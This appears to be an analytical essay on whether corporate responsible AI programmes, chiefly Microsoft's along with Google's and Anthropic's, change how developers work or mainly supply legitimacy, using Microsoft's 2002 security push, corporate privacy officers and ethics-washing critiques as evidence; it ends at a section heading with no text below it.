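# Corporate responsible AI programmes: do they change how developers work, or mainly provide legitimacy?

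## What a responsible AI programme promises and how it works

A responsible AI programme is the set of principles, internal rules, staff, reviews, training and public reports that a company uses to try to keep its AI within stated values. Observers disagree about what these programmes do. Some think they change how developers work. Others think they mainly provide legitimacy, the general belief among outsiders that an organisation's conduct is proper. Critics who hold this second view often speak of ethics washing, which means signalling a commitment to ethics without acting on it. A third group thinks the effect depends on how much power the programme's staff have.

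The programmes began with written principles. Microsoft drafted a set in 2016 and formally adopted it in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Google published its own in 2018 and has issued a transparency report every year since 2019, according to its *Responsible AI*. Few people would disagree with such principles, but they are hard to build from. The fairness entry in Microsoft's *Principles and approach* reads "AI systems should treat all people fairly", which leaves an engineer to work out what fairness means for a speech recogniser or a loan model, and how to check for it.

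Companies hired specialists and wrote rules. Microsoft produced the first version of its internal Responsible AI Standard in 2019, started a network of "champions" inside its divisions in 2020, and published a rewritten Standard in June 2022. In that second version, Microsoft (2022) pointed its teams to Fairlearn, a Python toolkit for measuring and reducing differences in how a system treats groups of people. Its rules on data also drew on the datasheet, a form that the researcher Timnit Gebru and her colleagues devised for documenting the datasets used to train and test models.

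From 2023, AI developers added commitments that addressed catastrophe more than unfairness. Leading developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July of that year. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities of its strongest models trigger which safeguards. These capabilities might include giving practical help with a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other organisations signed the government-backed Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Microsoft published its own framework in February 2025.

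### The parts of a programme

Microsoft's programme makes a good main case because it has most of the parts found in programmes elsewhere and because at least one version of its internal rules is public.

The programme has six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The internal standard turns each principle into goals, seventeen of them in the 2022 text. Fairness, for example, has goals on equal quality of service for different demographic groups, on how a system allocates resources and opportunities, and on stereotyping and demeaning output. Each goal sets out an aim and the cases in which it applies. Fourteen also list numbered steps that a product team must take, in some cases followed by recommended tools and practices. The other three, on privacy, security and accessibility, only refer the team to separate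 company policies.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of use that get separate treatment, whatever the underlying technology. A restricted use is one on which the company's Office of Responsible AI has placed specific limits, usually on building or deploying it at all. A sensitive use is one that could seriously affect someone's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights; the team must notify the Office and accept further checks. An unsupported use is one that people might foreseeably try although the system wasn't designed or tested for it, such as using a program that reads handwriting to authenticate signatures.

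The impact assessment ties a product to these rules. A team fills it in early, typically while still defining the product's purpose. The assessment lists the system's intended uses, the people it affects, the ways it could fail or be abused, and an initial idea for reducing each harm. One prompt in Microsoft's guide to the form is to imagine "a very negative news story about the system". This could serve the public and the company's reputation equally well, and nothing in the form separates the two motives. Designated reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts, and the team must revisit it at least once a year, whenever it adds a use, and before each new stage of release.

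A pre-release review is the required internal check before a product or feature goes to users. Reviewers look at test results and the safeguards the team has added. If a system is novel or high-impact, a red team first attacks it to find its failures. Microsoft's central red team ran more than 100 of these operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before.

Responsible AI programmes also produce documentation for people outside the team. A model card is a short document describing how a developer built a model, what the model is for and where it falls short. Microsoft publishes model cards for its own models. It also publishes similar cards for finished applications and for the platforms on which customers build, and has issued 20 of these since January 2026. The cards are mainly for customers, who need to know what they are buying and which uses to avoid.

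After release, the programme responds to incidents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists over 11,000 submissions in 2025 to the centre that investigates problems with its products, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28% of the cases as no vulnerability and 13% as harm that the AI itself had caused. It has also written standard procedures for 13 types of incident. The last component of the programme is the annual public report, which is the source of these figures, and the company chooses what to include in it.

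### Process commitments and outcome commitments

A process commitment is a promise to follow a procedure, whatever its result. An outcome commitment is a promise that something will or will not be built, sold or allowed to happen. Much of the disagreement over these programmes comes from mistaking process commitments for outcome commitments.

Microsoft's rule that reviewers must approve an impact assessment before development starts is a process commitment. The company keeps it if the approvals are on file, even if the product later turns out to discriminate. Its policy not to design or deploy AI for purposes that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring, is an outcome commitment. Microsoft adopted this policy when the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and would break it by shipping such a system, even if the paperwork was done carefully. An outcome commitment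 can stay close to existing law, as in this case, where Microsoft restricted these uses because legislators had already outlawed them.

Some outcome commitments depend on the company's own judgement. Under its frontier framework, Microsoft undertakes to pause development and deployment until better mitigations exist if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. An observer could in principle tell whether a pause happened, but Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient mitigation.

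The Standard's goals that are worded as outcomes are harder to classify. For example, AI systems that allocate opportunities are supposed to minimise disparities between groups. What kind of promise this is becomes clear only in the later clauses on what a team must do when its product falls short.

| Goal in the 2022 Standard | What the product has to meet | What follows if it does not |
|---|---|---|
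| Human oversight and control | Release criteria that the team defines | The team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until it can close it |
| Allocation of resources and opportunities | A maximum difference between groups, which the team sets | The team reassesses the design, documents any factors that justify the remaining difference, and informs customers |
| Reliability and safety | Error rates and operating conditions that the team defines as acceptable | The team reconsiders the intended uses and updates the documentation |
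| Monitoring, where a sensitive use needs stricter quality control | Release criteria for that use | The Office of Responsible AI reviews the results and decides how to proceed |
| Fitness for purpose | Evidence that the system solves the stated problem | The team withdraws the use from its marketing and warns customers, closes the gap, or discontinues the system |

Under the goals in these rows, a missed criterion never stops a release by itself. Discontinuing a product is mentioned once, as one option among several. Elsewhere in the Standard, reviewers could withhold their approval of the impact assessment, but there is no rule for when they should. The goals are therefore commitments to follow a process, and fairly weak ones, since in most cases the team that must meet the threshold also sets it. Still, a team that has to measure a disparity will at least learn that it exists, and it has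 to tell customers some of what it learns.

Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. It has publicly described the new version's architecture but said little about individual clauses, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the consequences of failure have become stricter.

### Microsoft's programme in 2026

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the Responsible AI Council, the programme's senior body, which meets quarterly. Its members are corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including sales and engineering. Each has division-level leaders who carry out policy changes. Below them, champions within the product groups help their colleagues apply the Standard in daily work. The Office of Responsible AI develops the policies, manages this network and runs the programme that reviews sensitive uses. Responsible AI leaders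 also report to a committee of the company's board. The vice presidents both answer for their groups' compliance and represent those groups on the Council, which can strengthen the rules' authority within a group or give a request for an exception a powerful sponsor.

More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new Standard. It has a chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and, for the first time, a chapter for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. The developer chapter separates models, platforms and applications. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular scenarios, such as frontier models or agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence). For chatbots that people use for companionship or emotional support, teams must discourage human-like behaviour in the system and set limits that keep users from emotional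 entanglement, with extra protection for young people. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the company chose this design so that it could change the scenario rules quickly as capabilities and laws change. Staff analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while preparing the Standard, so the programme is now partly a compliance operation.

Microsoft reports that 99% of employees have completed the latest edition of Trust Code, its business conduct course, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic. The figure was also 99% in January 2025, when the course was compulsory for all employees. Nearly all staff have therefore encountered the subject, but completion rates give almost no indication of what they do afterwards. The workshops on finding security threats in agentic systems, which drew more than 3,000 engineers, seem closer to developers' work, but Microsoft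 again reports only attendance.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for pre-release review, about ten for every working day. Staff answer a few factual questions, and the system assigns the case a route and a list of requirements. Microsoft says this fits the burden to the risk, but it also means that the total combines checks of very different depth. Over the same twelve months, the Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases, nearly a quarter of the 1,900 or so it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and the life sciences and a tenth in financial services.

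Microsoft does not disclose how many of these reviews ended in refusal or redesign. In its section on release decisions, the company counts cases by technology and by sector, then presents case studies, all of them about products that reached users. The published numbers could be the same whether the programme turned down one proposal in five or none.

The case studies do describe changes. While testing the image generator MAI-Image-1, the development team found that it sometimes put children into pictures when the request had only implied them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless images. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, went through a sensitive use review because of its agentic capabilities. It asks the user for approval before it sends or alters anything, unless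 the user has already given permission, and it refuses to assess the performance of individual employees. These design decisions limit the products somewhat. But the case studies don't show whether a reviewer insisted on them or the engineers would have made them anyway, which both sides of the dispute would want to know.

### One product, step by step

Suppose a Microsoft team wants to sell employers a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The steps the team would follow come from the 2022 Standard, Microsoft's guides and training material, and the 2026 report. These sources date from different years, so today's process may differ in places.

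The team starts with the impact assessment. It first checks the current list of restricted uses. Assuming the list has no entry for ranking applicants, the team goes on to the questions about sensitive uses. The tool meets one of the triggers, a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training unit on the review process, lists employment among the services whose denial makes a use sensitive. The goal on allocating opportunities also applies, and Microsoft's guide to the assessment illustrates that goal with an automated hiring system that is biased against women.

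The team must now report the tool to the Office of Responsible AI as early as possible. An employee enters the case in a central submission tool, which routes it to the local champion. The champion gathers the facts with the Office and the product team, works through a guided analysis of the effects on individuals and society, and looks for earlier cases that could settle the matter. If there are none, or if the case needs more expertise, it goes to a working group on sensitive uses, then to the full Aether Committee, an internal advisory body, and finally to the senior leadership team, which decides novel cases of high impact. Hiring software is hardly novel, so a case like this one would probably never reach the leadership team. The training unit that describes these steps is undated and may describe an older structure. In the 2026 report, the programme belongs to the Office, and Microsoft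 describes the Office's part in it as guidance.

The champion investigates and advises, but the reviewers named in the division's compliance process formally decide, because development cannot start without their approval. The Office can add requirements, and it makes the final decision if the tool fails an evaluation specific to its sensitive use.

They might set technical conditions, require training and oversight, or shrink the project. In a real case from the same training unit, a police force asked Microsoft for facial recognition to check drivers at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved about inside. The working group refused to support the traffic stops because it judged the technology too immature to contain the harm of a wrong match, and the customer gave up that part. The group allowed a trial version in the prisons, provided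 that people kept control of the system and that the customer trained its staff, reported back, and returned to Microsoft before going any further. Similarly, the ranking tool might go ahead only as a pilot, with a recruiter reading every application and no automatic rejections. The case is also evidence that refusals happen, though it is a single case that the company selected to teach the process.

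The team must also show that the tool is fit for purpose by documenting what the ranking is meant to represent and how well it does so. If "good candidate" in the training data means "somebody the employer hired before", the score measures past hiring decisions and perhaps little else. If the team added a feature that infers enthusiasm from video interviews, it would face a closer check. Microsoft (2022) announced in the blog post introducing the 2022 Standard that it would carefully analyse every system claiming to infer people's emotional states, using the fitness-for-purpose goal to test validity at the outset.

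Next, the team tests the tool for fairness. Before the test, it sets the largest difference it will accept between the shares of men and women who reach the shortlist. In a hypothetical example, the limit is 5 percentage points, and the tool shortlists 30% of the men and 22% of the women. The gap is 8 points, so the team must go back to the training data, the features and the objective that the model optimises. If this brings the gap down to only 6 points, the team documents any factors that it thinks justify the remaining gap, tells customers about it, and may still release the tool if its reviewers agree.

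The choice of measure also matters, because the Standard permits either an absolute or a relative difference. If a tool shortlists 3% of male applicants and 2% of female applicants, the absolute gap is one percentage point, well within the limit, but a woman's chance of being shortlisted is a third lower than a man's. A team could follow every step in good faith and still approve a tool that many people would call discriminatory.

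At release, the team publishes the tool's capabilities, limits and unsupported uses. It must have a plan for switching features off and rolling the system back, monitor the tool in use, and check each year whether the definitions of restricted and sensitive uses apply. If Microsoft had instead bought the tool from another company for its own recruiters, the deployer chapter would apply. Staff would check whether the use is restricted, and so cannot proceed, or sensitive, and so needs review. They would also record any risk remaining after mitigation and their reasons for going ahead despite it. The bar on restricted uses is the only outcome commitment in the whole process.

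### Google and Anthropic

Google's programme is structured in much the same way. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves the release of models, while applications go through central expert reviews and separate forums. A council of senior managers and members of the parent company's board advises on longer-term risks. Google's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards. A recently added threshold covers models that could systematically manipulate the people they talk to. When Google launched Gemini 3, it published a report on how the model compared with the thresholds and why the company judged it safe to deploy.

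These promises to test, review and publish are commitments to follow a process. Google's clearest commitment to an outcome was its 2018 pledge to stay out of weapons and surveillance work, which it has since dropped, as the newsletter article *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* reported.

Anthropic's written commitments have moved in the same direction. Anthropic (2026) described version 3.0 of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that the revision abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. That commitment had been an outcome commitment of the strongest sort. Holden Karnofsky defended the change in his own name in *Responsible Scaling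 Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding.

Judging by its headings, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, now centres on a roadmap for safety work, risk reports with rules for their publication and redaction, and external review of those reports. These are mostly procedures. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. It valued the roadmap and risk reports for adding openness, but observed that both still rely largely on Anthropic's reporting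 about itself.

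## The case that the programmes change how developers work

People who think responsible AI programmes work usually argue that they do so by forming habits, not by persuading developers with principles. If a company makes a check a routine part of engineering and keeps it there long enough, they argue, developers come to see it as part of doing the job well, much as they see testing code before release. On this view, the programmes change developer culture, meaning what the people who build AI treat as good work. That culture shows in what developers do unprompted, what their employer rewards and which concerns they can safely raise.

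Microsoft wrote in 2026 that "governance only works when people can put it into practice", and that responsible AI has to be embedded in development processes. The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who have studied privacy staff in the United States and Europe, told the law professor Daniel Solove in an interview that companies had developed stronger practices in countries that encouraged a profession of privacy specialists. For that reason, they called professionalism "an immensely valuable regulatory strategy".

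### From a duty to a habit

The process starts when somebody has a named duty, since otherwise nobody is responsible for the problem. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, one of whom summed up the engineers' attitude as "we just make stuff". Assigning the duty to a specialist can still fail if the specialist has no power to act on it. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Many had spread procedures and tools, but they had no authority over the products, and the procedures often left a product's direction unchanged.

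The duty also needs to fall due at a fixed point in development, preferably early, while a team can still easily change its plans. Wang and colleagues found that teams tend to meet responsible AI concerns when they already think the product is ready, and then resent any delay. Starting earlier is hard in a large company. An interviewee in finance described thousands of teams working on thousands of models, about 80% of which never go into use, so specialists could not join every project at the outset. At a social media company, the specialists had settled for "time-boxes", in which a team postpones its launch by an agreed number of weeks and spends them on fairness work. Teams accept this because they know when it will end, but it commits them only to doing the work, whatever the result for users.

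Tools make the duty easier to carry out. Microsoft now has one called RAMPART, which turns red-team findings into tests that engineers can rerun whenever the system changes. A developer who can run such a test in minutes has little reason to skip it. But developers may come to rely on the tool to decide what the duty requires. Ahlawat and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers adapted their systems to the metrics in a fairness toolkit even where those metrics did not apply.

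Colleagues then spread the practice, since engineers are more likely to listen to someone on their own team than to a distant office. Microsoft's champions do this. But the work often falls to volunteers, many of them from marginalised groups, and does little for their careers. In interviews by Wang and colleagues, several people spoke of burnout, and one said the resulting turnover destroys what the organisation has learned.

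Rewards are the last step in making the practice normal, and they seem to be the weakest part of the process. Seven of the 16 interviewees said that people regard responsible AI as grunt work. Ten said it comes second to the product's usefulness and to financial success. An engineer who is promoted for shipping features, but gets nothing for finding a disparity between groups, will learn to put features first, whatever the training course taught.

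### Microsoft's security work after 2002

Supporters can point to a case at the same company where a similar process seems to have worked. In 2001 Microsoft had a small team, the Secure Windows Initiative, that helped individual product groups make their features safer. Michael Howard, a member of the team, recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this worked well but "simply wasn't scalable", because the specialists kept answering the same questions about code. That year two worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft's products, and some customers began to reconsider using its web server.

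On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sent all employees a memo on Trustworthy Computing. When they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". He cited the previous year's viruses and the damage that flaws did to customers' opinion of the company. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the whole memo and raised the possibility that it was a "PR smokescreen", which is roughly what critics of responsible AI programmes suspect today. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought the initiative, Microsoft's third on security in a year, was more likely to succeed than the other two because it came from the top of the company.

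Microsoft planned to have 7,000 programmers stop development in February 2002 for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a slide that cites the *New York Times*. Teams then reviewed the code of Windows Server 2003 and several other products in "security pushes". These were emergency measures, and the lasting change was the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks for each phase of a project. Senior leaders authorised it only in about 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*.

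*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes Microsoft's process, which the company was making mandatory for any software that handled personal information, ran in an organisation or connected to a network, except games for very young children. At the planning stage, the central security team assigned each product team an adviser, known as a "security buddy". During design, the product team built a threat model by going through the software component by component, listing what an attacker might want and how they could reach it, estimating the likelihood of harm and choosing a countermeasure. While writing the code, developers scanned it with programs that detected known kinds of error and used "fuzzing", which means feeding software malformed input to see whether it breaks.

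Two to six months before a product was finished, the central team carried out a Final Security Review. Like Microsoft's present reviews of AI products, it did more than pass or fail the product. It gave senior managers a picture of how well the product would withstand attack, and if reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the team was supposed to go back and fix the cause. Engineers took security training every year. Microsoft also planned to report measures of each team's performance to executives regularly, which gave managers a reason to care about those measures.

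The early results were good. In the two years after the release of Windows Server 2003, Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for its web server, the component that had worried customers in 2001, and it concerned a part not installed by default. Windows Server 2003 also had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities than its predecessor. Lipner and Howard helped to run the programme, so they had an interest in its success, and they warned that firm claims were premature because the samples were small and the periods short. Bulletin counts also depend on how hard outsiders look for flaws. However, later testimony also suggests improvement. James Forshaw, a researcher who had won a Microsoft bounty for his security work, wrote in Microsoft's anniversary collection that exploitable bugs were "definitely harder" to find than twenty years earlier, though there were more places to look.

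There is also some evidence about culture. David Weston, who began at Microsoft by attacking Windows to find its weaknesses, wrote in the same collection that he had once expected security to improve if the company kept hiring security engineers. He came to think that there could never be enough of them, and that good security was a by-product of good engineering. Supporters hope AI developers will reach almost exactly the same conclusion about fairness and safety. However, this is a senior employee's recollection in an anniversary article on the company's own website.

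This change seems to have taken a good deal of outside pressure. Microsoft had security specialists and methods before the worms, but the company-wide effort came after customers had begun to look for alternatives. Its standards later slipped, despite its famous security programme and strong commercial interest in security. In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into Microsoft's email service and reached the mailboxes of senior American officials. A government review board found that the company had "deprioritized" security investment and risk management, and that its security culture required an overhaul, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. According to GeekWire, the board concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos", meaning that of the 2002 memo. The intruders used a stolen signing key, so the failure is stronger evidence about how Microsoft ran its own systems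 than about how its programmers wrote code.

### The rise of the privacy officer

The second precedent is corporate privacy. It involves many companies and is closer to AI ethics because privacy, like fairness, is a contested idea. In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven American firms. The firms had no privacy policy in several important areas, and they did not follow the policies they had. Executives left the matter to mid-level managers, one of whom admitted that they usually did not know the right answer and "just try something".

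By 2012 leading firms looked very different. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) draws on more than sixty interviews in North America and Europe. The American firms in the sample had chief privacy officers in senior management, with access to the board. These officers spent about half their time with regulators, advocates and their counterparts elsewhere, and turned what they learned into internal rules that some of them called "company law". They also placed trained staff inside the business units to raise privacy questions while products were still being designed. One firm had twenty people working only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their units. Some firms built privacy checkpoints into the software that managers already used to track projects.

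Bamberger and Mulligan chose their interviewees by asking experts to name the leaders in the field, and they say the results do not describe firms in general. The research therefore shows how a company can build such a structure, but not that most companies did or that consumers gained privacy. Ari Waldman, who built on this work in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), has argued that companies constrain their privacy staff so tightly that the staff end up serving surveillance.

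Bamberger and Mulligan's best example of changed conduct is Yahoo. In 2004 it gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that the law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and money and started a human rights programme. Those changes may explain why Yahoo resisted, but members of Congress had also publicly humiliated its leaders over the Shi Tao case, which might have made the company more willing to resist even without a new programme.

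Outside pressure matters even more in this history than in Microsoft's. Smith had found that firms avoided acting on privacy unless an outside party explicitly required it. In 1995 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, began holding workshops on online privacy, and it later used its power over "unfair and deceptive" practices against companies. Forty-five states passed laws requiring firms to tell people when their data had leaked, so lapses that would otherwise have gone unnoticed became news stories. A professional association, with over 12,000 members by 2013, helped privacy officers share methods and argue for budgets.

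German law had for years required firms to have data protection officers. But Bamberger and Mulligan found that these officers had gained much of their authority only recently, under the same statute, as publicity, penalties and data breaches put firms' reputations at risk.

### Knowledge and speed

Supporters also argue that companies are better placed than legislators to write the detailed rules. The risks of an AI agent depend on what it remembers, which tools it can use and what permissions it holds. The engineers who build it can see and adjust these, while a legislator would have to guess them years in advance. Companies had the same advantage in security work. When somebody reported a flaw in a Microsoft product, the company could set its scanning tools to look for that kind of error everywhere else, and it revised its training each year as attacks changed.

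Law can also be an obstacle, because some rules restrict the collection of sensitive personal data, such as gender, that a company may need to measure whether its system treats groups differently. One of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed got around this by collecting pronouns instead.

The privacy research gives the argument some support. According to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground*, which is based on their interviews, privacy practices were strongest at firms in the United States and Germany, where regulation was more ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the rules were more rigid, firms tended towards box-ticking. Managers who were unsure what the law required depended on their privacy officers' judgement, which gave the officers influence. But the regulator that the American firms were uncertain about could punish them. The finding therefore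 favours flexible law with an active enforcer over detailed law, and provides little evidence about having no law at all.

Speed also has a drawback, because a company that is free to tighten a rule in a week is also free to drop one, as Google did with its pledge on weapons and surveillance. A company's superior knowledge helps the public only if the company shares it. Microsoft published an inaccurate account of what caused the 2023 intrusion and took about six months to correct it, doing so only after repeated questions from the review board, GeekWire reported.

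### Winning support with business reasons

The people who run these programmes can rarely give orders, so they persuade instead. Every person Wang and colleagues interviewed named bad publicity as a major motive for companies, and nearly all named legal compliance. Good publicity seemed to matter much less. Practitioners therefore keep lists of other companies' failures to show to reluctant managers.

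Practitioners choose other arguments to suit the listener. At a company that makes hiring software, the argument was that small firms and underserved communities would not buy a product they believed to be biased. One practitioner told a team that wanted as much data as possible that users would share more with a system that explained itself. Another tied responsible AI to a chief executive's letter about rigour and quality. Three interviewees recommended combining a number with a story about what a user experiences, though several said good numbers were hard to get. Attaching the work to a change the company is already paying for, such as a move to new hardware, also helps.

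These methods get things done, but they have drawbacks. "We try not to be a gate", one practitioner said. "We try to be a steering wheel." A concern with no business reason tends to drop out. At this person's company, privacy and bias testing got plenty of support, but the effects of AI on workers got less. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", in which staff can win changes that they present as legal compliance or product quality but struggle to win others. Fear of the press can also backfire. One company doing responsible AI work avoided any visible measure in case journalists found fault with it.

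### When the harm falls on somebody else

The main objection to the security precedent is that insecure software hurts the company that sells it, while many of AI's harms fall on other people. Suppose a tool for ranking job applicants wrongly rejects a qualified woman. She is not the customer, and she will probably never learn that the software was at fault. The employer who bought it may be satisfied. An interviewee in finance told Wang and colleagues that no company would care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets".

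Supporters have a partial answer. Code Red and Nimda first harmed Microsoft's customers, and then Microsoft itself, because those customers could see what had happened and could buy from another company. In privacy, too, the harm fell mostly on consumers, who often did not know about it until breach laws forced companies to tell them. Customers, regulators and journalists had helped create the companies' self-interest in preventing these harms. They could do the same for AI, and in some cases they already have. A bank that fears for its brand, or a company that fears what a lawsuit might uncover, has a reason to test its models even though the losses would fall on others.

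But this answer concedes that the programme's success depends on outsiders being able to detect the harm and penalise the company for it. A security flaw is fairly easy to recognise once found, but unfairness is harder because people disagree about how to measure it and a single rejected applicant cannot see a pattern. The precedents are therefore most encouraging for AI failures that customers notice or that the law already punishes, such as an agent leaking a client's files. They are much less encouraging for unfair rejections, unless a law or an outside audit brings them to light.

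## The case that the programmes mainly protect the company

If programmes work only where outsiders can detect harm and penalise the company for it, a company has much less reason to change its products where the harm is hidden. It may still have good reason to run a programme, because customers, legislators and job applicants can see the principles, the office and the annual report, and may think better of the company for them. Critics argue that a better reputation is the main thing most responsible AI programmes achieve.

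### What counts as ethics washing

The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making polluting practices look clean. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) traced the term to the internet law scholar Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018.

Ethics washing requires a company to signal a commitment to ethics that is deficient in some way, but writers disagree about what the deficiency is. Some define it by intention, so that a company is ethics washing if it sends the signal for the wrong reason, usually to gain good publicity or hold off regulation. According to Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, uses the term to mean that companies join an ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation. Others define it by behaviour, so that a company is ethics washing if its conduct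 does not match its signals closely enough. Critics can then judge the company by its own stated values without first proving a moral theory, though how close the match must be remains open.

What counts as evidence depends on the definition. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for a centre on AI ethics. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), Metzinger said nobody believed the gift was sincere. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, answered that even if people question a company's motives, "what counts for ethics is the outcome". Suppose an internal email showed that Facebook had paid for the centre only to look good. Under Metzinger's definition the email would be almost conclusive, even if the centre went on to publish damaging research about Facebook. Under a behavioural definition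 it would prove little, and a critic would have to examine what the centre published and what Facebook changed.

Outsiders rarely see such emails, so the behavioural definition is more useful to them. It also fits the question of whether developers work differently, because a review set up for cynical reasons can still catch a discriminatory hiring tool.

### Ethics in place of law

Wagner thought that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology had turned to ethics as the easy option. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind was then at the centre of a scandal because the health data of 1.6 million people had been shared without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for it. Wagner argued that a framework that promises to go beyond the law can also give a company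 an excuse to ignore the law.

He made a similar complaint about the European Commission, which planned to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. People can go to court over a fundamental right. If the Commission rewrites that right as an ethical guideline, companies can choose whether to respect it, and nobody has a legal remedy when they don't.

Wagner set six minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously. It must involve everyone with a stake early and regularly, have independent outside oversight, be open about why decisions were taken, have a stable and justified list of standards, not substitute ethics for rights, and state clearly what happens when it conflicts with the law. Microsoft's programme does fairly well on stable standards but worse on independent oversight and openness about decisions.

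Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the Commission's guidelines. According to Klöver and Fanta, 26 of its 52 members represented industry, 23 of them from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM and the rest from lobbying associations. Four members were experts in ethics. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", or things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they listed research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pressed the group to drop the term. The final text of April 2019 contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". In it, the group replaced an outcome commitment with a process commitment, under which companies should weigh and document "tensions".

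In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger described the ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". The mathematician Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on passages left out of the final guidelines, shared his disappointment. Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

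The episode is good evidence of what industry members wanted from this document, but weaker evidence of a general plan. Some cuts had other causes. A section on long-term risks shrank to a footnote after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. And although the document lost its red lines in 2019, legislators later banned social scoring in the AI Act.

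Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) distinguishes three possibilities: no binding law, moderate law that requires technical adjustments without reducing profits much, and law that restricts or bans a technology. Companies tend to accept the first two and oppose the third. Talk of fairness and bias suits this position because it presents a controversial product as something to adjust rather than ban. While San Francisco and three other cities were banning facial recognition, Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias. Large companies may even prefer such laws to none, since they can afford specialist compliance teams more easily than smaller rivals.

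Ochigame's main evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, a group that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and that the Media Lab later joined. In 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement on a Californian bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whether to jail people before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed these tools outright, but the statement listed minimum requirements for using them responsibly, such as checks for sampling bias and training for users. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down" what his researchers tried to say, but he kept the lab in it. The final version added that many experts thought it unjust to detain anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

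Ochigame was a party to this dispute, although the emails quoted in the article support the account. More seriously for the argument, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools, as Ochigame acknowledges. They had no sales to protect, so the statement may reflect a sincere preference for improving such tools over banning them. Ochigame would probably answer that this makes little difference, since the article describes the companies' influence on research as extremely successful "regardless of individual actors' intentions".

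### Why principles may not reach the product

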